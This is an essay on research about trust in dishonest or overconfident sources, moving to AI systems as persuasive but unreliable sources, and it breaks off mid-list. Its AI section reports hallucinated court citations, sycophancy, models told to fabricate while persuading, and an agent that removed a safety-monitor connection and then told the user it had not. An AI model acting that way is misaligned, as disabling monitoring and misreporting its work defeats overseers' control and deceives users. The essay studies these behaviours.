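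A denial is risky because the truth may come out. In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the applicant guilty or innocent. When the board found her guilty, students gave her an average hiring rating of 2.82 if she had denied deliberate fraud and 4.07 if she had apologized, but they rated her integrity about equally low in both cases, at 2.72 and 2.63.

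Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argue in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that people who stay silent when accused neither dispute their guilt nor promise to improve. Two laboratory studies in different countries supported the prediction that silence is a poor response to accusations about either competence or integrity. Denial's advantage over apology may extend to politicians. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment with a simulated debate, in which a candidate accused of sexual or financial misconduct won more votes by denying it than by apologizing.

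### How far trust recovers after a lie

The students judging the accountant had lost nothing, but *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied people whose partner cheated them in a game played for money. In each round, each of the 262 participants received $6, which they could keep or pass to their partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

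The researchers had scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the remaining five. Participants learned of these choices even if they had kept their money. Half also received false messages from the partner. Before the first round, the partner offered to return $12, and before the second, the partner wrote, "I'll really return $12 this time."

Participants who received the second lie were still 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money in that round than those who received no message, although they had just seen the partner break the same promise. But the partner's credibility did not last much longer. Before the third round, some participants received a new promise that the partner would always return $9. This made them 58 percentage points more likely to pass their money if the partner had never lied to them, but only about 7 points more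 likely if the partner had.

Consistent good behaviour eventually restored most of the trust lost to selfishness alone, but less of the trust lost to lies. The researchers project from their model that, in the long run, about 89% of participants would pass their money to a partner who had been selfish without lying, compared with 52% if the partner had also lied and then sent no further messages. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception. The long-run figures are projections because the game lasted only seven rounds, but the gap was still 36 percentage points in the sixth round.

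An apology without a promise had no reliable effect on whether participants passed their money. The accountant's apology may have worked better partly because she said the mistake would not happen again. The partner's apology also offered no explanation or compensation.

### Why people may stay anyway

Dishonesty greatly harms a source, but even in the game, the model projects that about half of the deceived participants would go on trusting a partner who had lied to them twice. People outside the laboratory have further reasons to stay with a dishonest source.

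Audiences may want results from a source rather than truthful reports. In the second accountant experiment, students were almost as willing to hire a guilty applicant who apologized for deliberate fraud as one who apologized for a mistake (average ratings of 4.07 and 4.21). They rated the fraudulent applicant much lower on honesty (2.63 compared with 4.60) but higher on competence (5.78 compared with 4.30). Her perceived competence seems to have largely made up for her dishonesty. It may also have helped that her fraud reduced a client's taxes, so students could expect her to be dishonest on behalf of the firm's clients rather than against them.

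Ability made up for dishonesty less well in the first experiment than in the second. In the first, hiring ratings after an apology were 3.57 for fraud and 4.56 for a mistake, and ratings of integrity predicted hiring about twice as strongly as ratings of competence. In the second, the board's ruling may have reassured students because it let the guilty applicant keep her licence.

Choosing a dishonest source for its results makes sense only if people can see the results for themselves. A homeowner can hire a builder who lies about his past, because she can inspect his work. But an investor who hires a dishonest fund manager for his excellent returns has a problem if she knows about those returns only from him.

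People may also decide that a lie was a mistake. The accountant's false return was the same in every version of the video, but after an apology, students rated her integrity at 5.32 if the researchers had told them she misunderstood the tax code and 2.73 if they had been told she cheated. The experiment therefore shows how much a source gains from this reinterpretation, but not how often people make it. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues note that real violations are often ambiguous enough to allow either reading. However, the accountant looked less competent when people blamed her knowledge. A politician whose supporters attribute every falsehood to error should eventually start to look inept, unless the errors seem like ones anybody could have made.

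Finally, people may have no better source. Employees cannot easily leave an untrustworthy boss, so they will see how the boss behaves after a lie, as Schweitzer and colleagues point out. Someone who leaves after the first lie misses any later good behaviour that might restore trust. Sources with a captive audience may therefore recover from a lie more easily.

None of these experiments compared the three reasons, but researchers could compare them by offering people an honest rival. Someone who stays because they have no alternative should switch to a rival who is even slightly better. Someone who wants results should switch only if the rival delivers as much, and someone who thinks the lie was a mistake may see no reason to switch. The students in the accountant experiments rated only one applicant, so their answers do not show whether they would have preferred an equally able, honest one.

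### Confidence as a sign of ability

People often cannot observe a source's ability and have to infer it from how the source talks. Price et al. (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, roughly matching how often he was right. The other adviser was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence also influenced how many correct predictions they thought he had made.

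Price et al. use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This rule of thumb is reasonable when advisers have no motive to exaggerate, since confidence and accuracy often go together, though sometimes only weakly. It fails when an adviser can profit from sounding sure.

The students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw how the stocks performed. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) explains that both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right 18 times out of 24. The overconfident adviser stated about 15 percentage points more confidence than the other, so he looked better whenever both were right.

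### Two equally accurate advisers

Suppose two advisers give the same answers to 20 questions, each about whether an investment will pay off, and 15 of the answers are right. One adviser says he is certain every time. The other says she is 90% sure of ten answers, nine of which are right, and 60% sure of the other ten, six of which are right. An investor gains $100 by following correct advice and loses $300 by following wrong advice, so advice is worth following only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct.

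| | Always certain | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers expected from stated confidence | 20 | 15 |
| Actual correct answers | 15 | 15 |
| Errors made with at least 90% confidence | 5 | 1 |
| Questions on which this adviser gave the right answer more confidence than the other did | 15 | 5 |
| Result of investing whenever stated confidence is above 75% | $0 | $600 gain |

Before anyone checks the answers, the certain adviser looks better, because an investor who takes both advisers at their word expects him to be right every time. Once the errors come out, the investor learns that he is right only 75% of the time when he claims certainty, while the other adviser is right 90% of the time when she says 90% and 60% of the time when she says 60%. She is no more accurate overall, but she is more useful because her stated confidence shows the investor which answers are safer to act on.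 An adviser who sounds equally sure of everything, as AI systems often do, doesn't help the investor tell which five answers are wrong.

A listener can see an adviser's errors and still miss his overconfidence. Someone who asks after each question which adviser came closer to the truth will pick the certain adviser 15 times out of 20. To notice the overconfidence, the listener has to compare how sure the adviser sounded with how often he was right. Children may not make this comparison. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults and children aged five and six all used confidence and accuracy to judge a source, but only the adults used calibration.

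Some adults are wary of highly confident advisers even before seeing them make errors. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think more reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems highly certain. Advisers can also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, as a calibrated adviser does.

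### What a confident witness loses by being wrong

Experiments with courtroom witnesses show that listeners can correct for the confidence heuristic when a witness is clearly wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) describes the original experiment, in which a confident witness to a car accident seemed more credible than a hesitant one until both proved wrong about another matter. The hesitant witness then seemed more credible. According to the British Psychological Society, the error concerned only what the witnesses had been doing earlier that day.

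A follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), concluded that credibility ultimately depends on whether witnesses had good reason to believe what they said. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) repeated this test online with 108 people. Two witnesses disagreed about which driver had caused an accident, but both identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. Only one was sure of the identification. Participants then learned that both had picked the wrong man, and later that the real passenger was that man's identical twin. They rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6.

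| | Confident witness | Hesitant witness |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| After both proved wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| After learning about the twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |

Participants also chose whose testimony to believe. The share choosing the confident witness fell from 63% to 22% after the error, then returned to 63% once participants knew about the twin. The excusable mistake therefore did little lasting harm to his credibility, which helps explain why people might want to see a favoured source's falsehood as an excusable mistake.

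A second experiment with 109 people tested the reverse case, in which both witnesses identified the right man but participants then learned that neither could have seen his face. The confident witness's credibility fell from 4.79 to 3.43, below the hesitant witness's 3.94. Participants marked the confident witness down for claiming to know something he could not have known, even though he was right.

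### What checking costs

Participants in the witness experiments saw the evidence of error. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when people have to pay for it. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. They knew the adviser had seen full-body photographs. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. In each group, some were right about all the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. More accurate guesses earned participants more tickets in a prize draw.

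In the first experiment, 184 participants estimated weights from ten photographs and learned the correct weight after each of the first five. They rated advisers who had been confident and wrong lowest, at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for those who had been hesitant and wrong. The advisers' influence depended on their accuracy, and their confidence made no reliable difference. But even advisers who had been wrong five times in a row moved people about 54% of the way towards their next suggestions, compared with 84% for accurate advisers. Participants may have kept listening because these advisers had seen better photographs and nobody else was offering advice.

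A second experiment, with 377 participants, compared free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, feedback in exchange for one ticket per photograph, and no feedback. Participants could win at most two tickets per photograph. With free feedback, people again gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. With no feedback, people moved 93% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 60% of the way towards that of hesitant ones.

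Participants seemed more cautious in their ratings than in their behaviour. They rated their trust in a confident and accurate adviser at 3.54 when they could not check the answers and 4.41 when they could, but followed the advice about equally in both cases.

When feedback cost a ticket, only 44% of participants bought any. They were less likely to check a confident adviser (35% bought feedback at least once) than a hesitant one (53%). Confident advisers were about twice as influential as hesitant ones among people who bought no feedback, but confidence made no difference among buyers. People chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

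Declining to pay may have been sensible, since a ticket was a high price and someone who is honestly 95% sure is rarely wrong. But this also means an adviser who exaggerates confidence attracts less of the scrutiny that would expose the exaggeration. Sah and colleagues point out that predictions by political candidates and management consultants are often too vague, too conditional or too far in the future to check. A confident source in these fields may never face the kind of clear evidence of error that discredited the witness.

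## Why knowing that a source is unreliable does not cancel its influence

Psychologists have found several ways a source can influence people who know it is unreliable and intend to discount what it says. Much depends on when people learn that the source is unreliable and whether they apply this to the particular claim.

### Remembering the message but not the source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles on current controversies, each followed by the name of its author or publisher. The same article carried a trusted name for some students and a distrusted name for others. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named as its source either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which only 1% had.

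Students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, scoring 84% and 82% on a quiz. Immediately after reading, the share of students who had moved towards an article's conclusion exceeded the share who had moved away from it by 23 percentage points for trusted sources and 7 points for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the figures were about 12 and 14 points. The trusted sources' advantage had disappeared, although students' ratings of the sources' trustworthiness had not changed significantly.

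Psychologists use the term "sleeper effect" when a discounted message becomes more influential over time. Forgetting the source does not fully explain it, because more than half the students could still name the distrusted sources after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people may know where an argument came from but no longer think of its source when the topic comes up.

Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and the study had no comparison group that didn't read the articles. Later researchers often failed to find the effect, and Capon and Hulbert (1973) concluded in *The Sleeper Effect* that it appeared only under restrictive conditions.

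*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets to identify those conditions. Among people who had a reason to discount a message, agreement rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. It rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average the message did not become more persuasive. Agreement with trusted sources fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, so the gap between trusted and distrusted sources usually narrows because trusted sources lose influence.

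The rise in agreement depended heavily on why people had discounted the message. Agreement rose by 0.22 standard deviations when people had learned from a disclaimer that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when they had learned that its source was not credible. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those rises would be 5.5 points and half a point. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the disclaimers always came after the message. The effect was strongest when people were able and motivated to think about the arguments and learned only afterwards why they should doubt them.

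The sleeper effect therefore poses little risk to readers who already know that a columnist is unreliable, but more to readers who find an article convincing before they learn that its author is a fraud.

Distrusted sources also had some immediate influence. People who had just received a message they had reason to discount agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had not received it. Being influenced in this way is not necessarily a mistake, since an unreliable source can still make a good argument. It is a mistake if people accept a fact on the source's word and later forget who said it.

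Reminding people that a source is unreliable may reduce its influence. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, agreement with a distrusted speaker rose slightly over time among people who were not reminded of the speaker before being asked again, and fell slightly among those who were. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warning labels on fake news. A reader who sees the story again without its label may believe it.

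### Reasoning from a claim after a correction

People can also remember a correction and still reason as if the original claim were true. This is called the continued influence effect. In a standard test, participants read that a waterworks has shut down because a pharmaceutical company poisoned the river. They then read that there is no evidence against the company, but many still agree that it should take responsibility.

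One explanation is that readers build a mental picture of the event, and removing the company from it leaves the death of the fish without a cause. Corrections work better when they supply another cause, although even then the first story often keeps some influence.

Pointing out that a source is unreliable also reduces a claim's influence without removing it. In *Don't believe them!*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) gave participants made-up news reports, such as one in which a researcher said that a blood-pressure drug relieved symptoms of menopause. Participants then answered questions that drew on the claim, for example whether health insurance should cover the drug for this use. The table shows how much their answers relied on the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first experiment had 292 participants and the second had 564.

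| What participants read | Experiment 1, person | Experiment 2, person | Experiment 2, media outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 | 3.90 | 4.28 |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | 6.63 | 6.71 |
| False claim, and the source has a conflict of interest | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.18 |
| False claim, and the source has a record of false claims | – | 4.71 | 5.30 |
| False claim, and a correction | 4.62 | – | – |
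| False claim, a correction and a conflict of interest | 4.17 | – | – |

In the first experiment, the unchallenged claim raised scores by 2.76 points. Revealing the conflict of interest removed about 60% of that increase, a correction removed about 80%, and the two together removed nearly all of it. In the second experiment, a record of false claims reduced the claim's influence by about 70% when the source was a person and 58% when it was a media outlet. Ecker and colleagues suggest that people are more forgiving of media outlets because they publish a lot, work under time pressure and have many different authors.

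Participants were not clearly wrong to remain influenced by what the source said after these attacks on it, since an unreliable source may still be right and they knew nothing else about the drug. Remaining influenced after an outright correction is better evidence of faulty reasoning, although some readers may have doubted the correction too.

### Whose credibility matters, and when

Researchers have disagreed about whether the credibility of the original source or that of the corrector matters more when misinformation is corrected. In *Testing the role of source credibility on memory for inferences*, Guillory (2012) examined whether people rely more on a correction to political information when it comes from a credible source. In a 2013 article, Guillory and Lisa Geraci reported that they do, and that the corrector's trustworthiness matters more than expertise. Ecker and Antonio reached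 a similar conclusion in 2021. But a 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that the original source's credibility strongly affected how much misinformation continued to influence people after it was corrected, while the corrector's credibility had no significant effect.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) varied the credibility of both the accuser and the corrector in one experiment with 435 participants, using the waterworks story. Each source was either a journalist with an example of accurate reporting or a blogger with an example of misleading reporting. When participants learned this before reading each statement, the credibility of each source mattered about equally. A credible accuser made the accusation's influence last longer, and a credible corrector weakened it more.

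Other participants learned about each source only after they had read its statement and answered questions about the story. When the researchers tested them 45 minutes later, the sources' credibility did not affect their conclusions. Yet when they saw the descriptions again, they rated the bloggers as much less credible than the journalists. They knew how to judge a source but had not revised their conclusions to match.

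This seems to conflict with the drug experiments, in which criticism of the source came after the claim and still worked. But in those experiments the text told readers to disregard or doubt the claim itself, and the questions came about a minute later. Hey and colleagues only described the source and left participants to work out what that meant for the claim. People may need someone to tell them how a source's unreliability affects its claims, or a reason to work it out themselves.

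### Fake videos that still damage reputations

A falsehood can also change how people feel about someone even if they don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues studied this with deepfakes, videos that use AI to imitate a real person. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in 2021. Some American participants saw a fake video of Representative Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

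Viewers found the fake videos much less believable than genuine ones but still thought worse of both politicians afterwards. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, partly because opponents already rated them so low. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week.

Viewers suspected that the videos were fake but didn't know it, so "realize" is slightly too strong. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that Pelosi praised the rioters has some reason to think less of her. But two results suggest that the unpleasant association also did some of the harm by itself. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Americans who saw the fake video twice thought still worse of Pelosi, though they found it no more believable.

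The gap between belief and liking that protects politicians who say false things can therefore also hurt the victims of a falsehood.

### Believing by default

In the waterworks experiment, participants who knew nothing about the accuser believed him about as much as other participants believed the respected journalist. The communication researcher Timothy Levine would expect this, because according to his truth-default theory, people normally accept what others tell them without considering that it might be a lie. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive, an inconsistent story or a warning from someone else.

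Levine argues that believing others by default serves people well because most statements are honest and lies are hard to spot. In studies that ask people to distinguish truths from lies, they are right only about 54% of the time on average.

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) show in *Why Don't People Lie More?* that suspicion helps little. They asked 100 students to record two short videos each, one describing a real news story and one an invented story. Another 193 people each watched 20 of the videos and earned money for judging them correctly. The viewers believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, so they were right about 52% of the time.

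These viewers knew that half the videos were false, and they believed 54% of them overall. They therefore knew roughly how often to disbelieve, but not which videos to disbelieve. If 90% of statements were true, someone who judged them as these viewers did would be right about 55% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. People who cannot check a known liar's statements can lower their confidence in all of them, but they can seldom pick out the lies.

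The speakers expected viewers to do better, predicting that they would believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. In a separate survey of 1,011 Americans, respondents also expected a true statement to be 19 to 26 percentage points more convincing than the same statement told as a lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia warn that people who overestimate how convincing the truth is may do too little to make honest statements credible and may be poorly prepared for other people's lies.

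This belief may also keep some people honest. In a third experiment, students could choose which kind of video to make. When a successful lie paid twice as much as a successful truth, 33% chose to lie. When they no longer had to convince anyone and lying still paid double, 81% did. But overconfidence in the truth cannot be the only reason most students stayed honest when they had to persuade. If they shared the earlier speakers' expectations, a lie with a 51% chance of paying double still had a higher expected payoff than a truth with a 67% chance of success.

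### Are people gullible or vigilant?

*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and six colleagues, argues that people cannot simply be gullible. If speakers could deceive listeners whenever they liked, listeners would eventually stop paying attention and communication would break down. The paper concludes that people must have ways of checking both who is speaking and whether a statement fits what they already know. Co-author Hugo Mercier went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information. He thinks most propaganda and advertising persuades few people who were not already sympathetic.

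Mercier also explains widespread false beliefs, arguing that people have little reason to examine beliefs that have few consequences for them. For example, many people said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child-abuse ring, but hardly any of them acted as if children were in danger there.

Both theories allow people to accept a plausible statement when they have no reason for doubt, and both expect them to discount a source with a bad record if they know about it in time. The vigilance theory has more trouble explaining what happens when people learn about the record later, because a vigilant reader who discovers that an accuser often misleads people should reconsider the accusation. Participants in the waterworks experiment did not. Mercier could reply that nothing was at stake in a fictional story about dead fish. Researchers could test this by repeating the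 experiment and paying participants for correct conclusions. If participants then revised their conclusions, the earlier failure would look more like a lack of effort than an inability.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton described a similar lapse in a 2002 speech. A reader finds a newspaper article on a subject he knows well and sees that the journalist has completely misunderstood it. He then turns the page and reads the foreign news as if it were more reliable. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it.

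Many readers recognize the experience, but Crichton's account is only an anecdote. The closest test here is the second experiment by Ecker and colleagues, which also asked how far participants would believe new claims from the same source. Belief in a media outlet's new claims averaged 5.89 out of 10 when nobody had criticized it and 4.63 when participants had read that it had a history of false claims. They had not forgotten its record, but they had read about it only minutes earlier, and the new claims concerned similar subjects. The drop was larger when the source was a person, from 5.86 to 4.10, so people may indeed be somewhat more forgiving of newspapers.

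Researchers could test Crichton's account directly by giving one group of doctors a newspaper with an error about medicine that only a specialist would notice, and another group the same paper without the error. They would then measure how much each group believes the paper's foreign news, both immediately and a week later. If Crichton is right, the first group will notice the error but believe the foreign news just as much as the second group.

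The researchers could also remind some doctors of the error before asking about the foreign news. If those doctors were more cautious than the rest, the rest had probably not thought of the error. If the reminder made no difference, the doctors may have decided that bad medical reporting is weak evidence about the quality of the foreign reporting. That would be a judgement about the newspaper rather than amnesia, and it could be correct.

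### When a warning makes things worse

Regulators often require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest so that clients can discount their advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely gave them suggestions, and some of these advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were too high.

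When estimators did not know about this incentive, advisers suggested about $20 on average and estimators guessed about $17. When the researchers disclosed it, advisers suggested about $24 and estimators guessed about $18. The warning led estimators to discount the advice by about $3 more, but advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so disclosure left the advisers better off and the estimators worse off.

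The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. In either case, estimators could not work out the right discount from the warning alone, because it disclosed the direction of the bias but not its size.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. In some of their experiments, people chose between two lotteries after an adviser recommended the worse one, which paid the adviser a bonus. People who learned about the bonus trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Rejecting it would have implied that they thought the adviser was dishonest, and some also felt pressure to help the adviser earn the bonus.

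People felt less pressure to follow an adviser's advice when someone else disclosed the adviser's conflict of interest, when they could choose in private, and when they could change their minds later. This pressure seems to depend on caring what the adviser thinks, so warnings about AI systems may not have the same effect.

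## AI systems as persuasive but unreliable sources

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Most chatbots run on language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A false statement from a chatbot is harder to interpret than one from a politician because it is unclear what, if anything, the chatbot believes or wants.

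### Four kinds of AI falsehood

The best-known kind of unreliability is hallucination, in which an AI system presents a false statement as fact. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. Some of the rise may come from people looking harder for such cases.

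Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable.

In instructed deception, a person tells the system to mislead someone. In one of their experiments, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to use made-up information while trying to change people's political opinions (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025).

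An AI system can also give a false account of its own actions without being asked to deceive. This matters more now that people use AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that OpenAI had assigned to move a program to a new setup. The agent removed the program's connection to a safety monitor, apparently to match an example it was working from, then told the user it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI discovered this on October 6, 2026.

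Hallucinations are most likely when the model knows little about the subject, and sycophancy does the most harm when the user is wrong. Instructed deception is most likely when whoever runs the system has something to gain from it. A false report about an agent's work can be especially hard to catch, because people often delegate work so that they don't have to look at it closely.

### Can a language model lie?

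Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can have the beliefs and intentions that lying traditionally requires.

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the chatbot cannot care about the truth, because its designers built it to produce text that looks like human writing. In their view, its statements are bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense even when they happen to be true. On this account, ChatGPT produces invented court cases and correct ones by the same process.

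Some researchers have looked for something like belief inside language models. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a program to tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activity, and it was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such programs failed on simple variations, such as sentences containing "not". The programs may have been detecting something that merely tends to accompany truth.

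The agent that denied removing the monitor is harder to explain for people who think models can only bullshit. According to ABC News, it had considered whether to preserve monitoring safeguards before it removed the connection, so it had not simply overlooked them. But it may have lost track of what it had done by the time it reported to the user. OpenAI suggested that the agent's behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

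The user sees only the agent's statement that the monitor is still there, and has to decide whether to check. That decision depends on how often such statements are false and how much harm a false one would do. The user can estimate both without settling whether the agent has beliefs.

The dispute matters more for predicting where falsehoods will occur. If a system misleads strategically, its falsehoods will cluster where they serve its goals and where nobody is checking, so a good test score would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes failures of reliability from strategic deception. It also points out that a system can influence someone's decision by leaving things out while every fact it gives is true, which is how Mary's answer about Valentino worked.

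### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know something. Its current test has 3,000 factual questions, which models can decline to answer. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and finds the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort settings.

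| Model | Developer | Date of result | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

A rate of 59% means that, of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and declined the rest. If the model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong, not 59%. A second model that answers only 50 correctly but has a rate of 11% gives five or six wrong answers, about 10% of the answers it gives. The first model is more useful to someone who can easily check its answers, and the second is more useful to someone who can't.

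GPT-6.2 Astra gets many questions right but shows little restraint when it lacks an answer. On the same test, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers. A user could rightly conclude that Astra can answer a wide range of questions and still be badly misled about which ones it can't.

These rates come from difficult questions, so errors are probably rarer in everyday use. Reported rates can also be inconsistent. In October, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at 11% and the earlier Argon's at 4%, but in November Voss gave Carbon's rate as 4.2%. Voss may have confused the two models, or Artificial Analysis may have measured Carbon again.

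### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers told 19 AI models to argue for a particular side of political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of the models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

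Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also gave the models different persuasive strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

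Many of those claims were false. Another AI model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

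| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training a model on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make up information, compared with telling it to use facts | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

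The last row suggests that falsehoods are more a side effect of AI persuasion than a cause of it. Models told to invent information made more false claims but were no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts for an assigned position may run out of accurate ones. Participants seem to have responded to the apparent amount of evidence without noticing how much of it was wrong.

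Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average system they tested. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average system made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

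These models are now old, and the researchers paid the participants. Unpaid people may not want to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a computer. But newer research gives no reason to think AI has become less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

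### Persuading people with accurate arguments

An AI system can be both persuasive and accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

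The results may differ from those of the British experiments because the tasks were different. Someone arguing against a false conspiracy theory has plenty of accurate evidence, while Hackenburg and colleagues assigned their models positions on contested issues, whether or not the evidence supported those positions.

*Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, a 2026 follow-up by Costello and colleagues, tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results, but telling the model to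 use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

Participants therefore could not reliably protect themselves by judging the quality of the argument. The accuracy of their beliefs afterwards depended largely on the researchers' instructions to the model, which participants could not see.

### From politicians to AI

It is tempting to conclude from research on politicians that people will keep trusting AI systems whatever they learn about their errors. The argument has four steps:

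1. Audiences keep relying on sources they know to be dishonest.
2. They do so because of group loyalty, approval of certain lies, perceived competence, a lack of feedback and a failure to remember or apply warnings.
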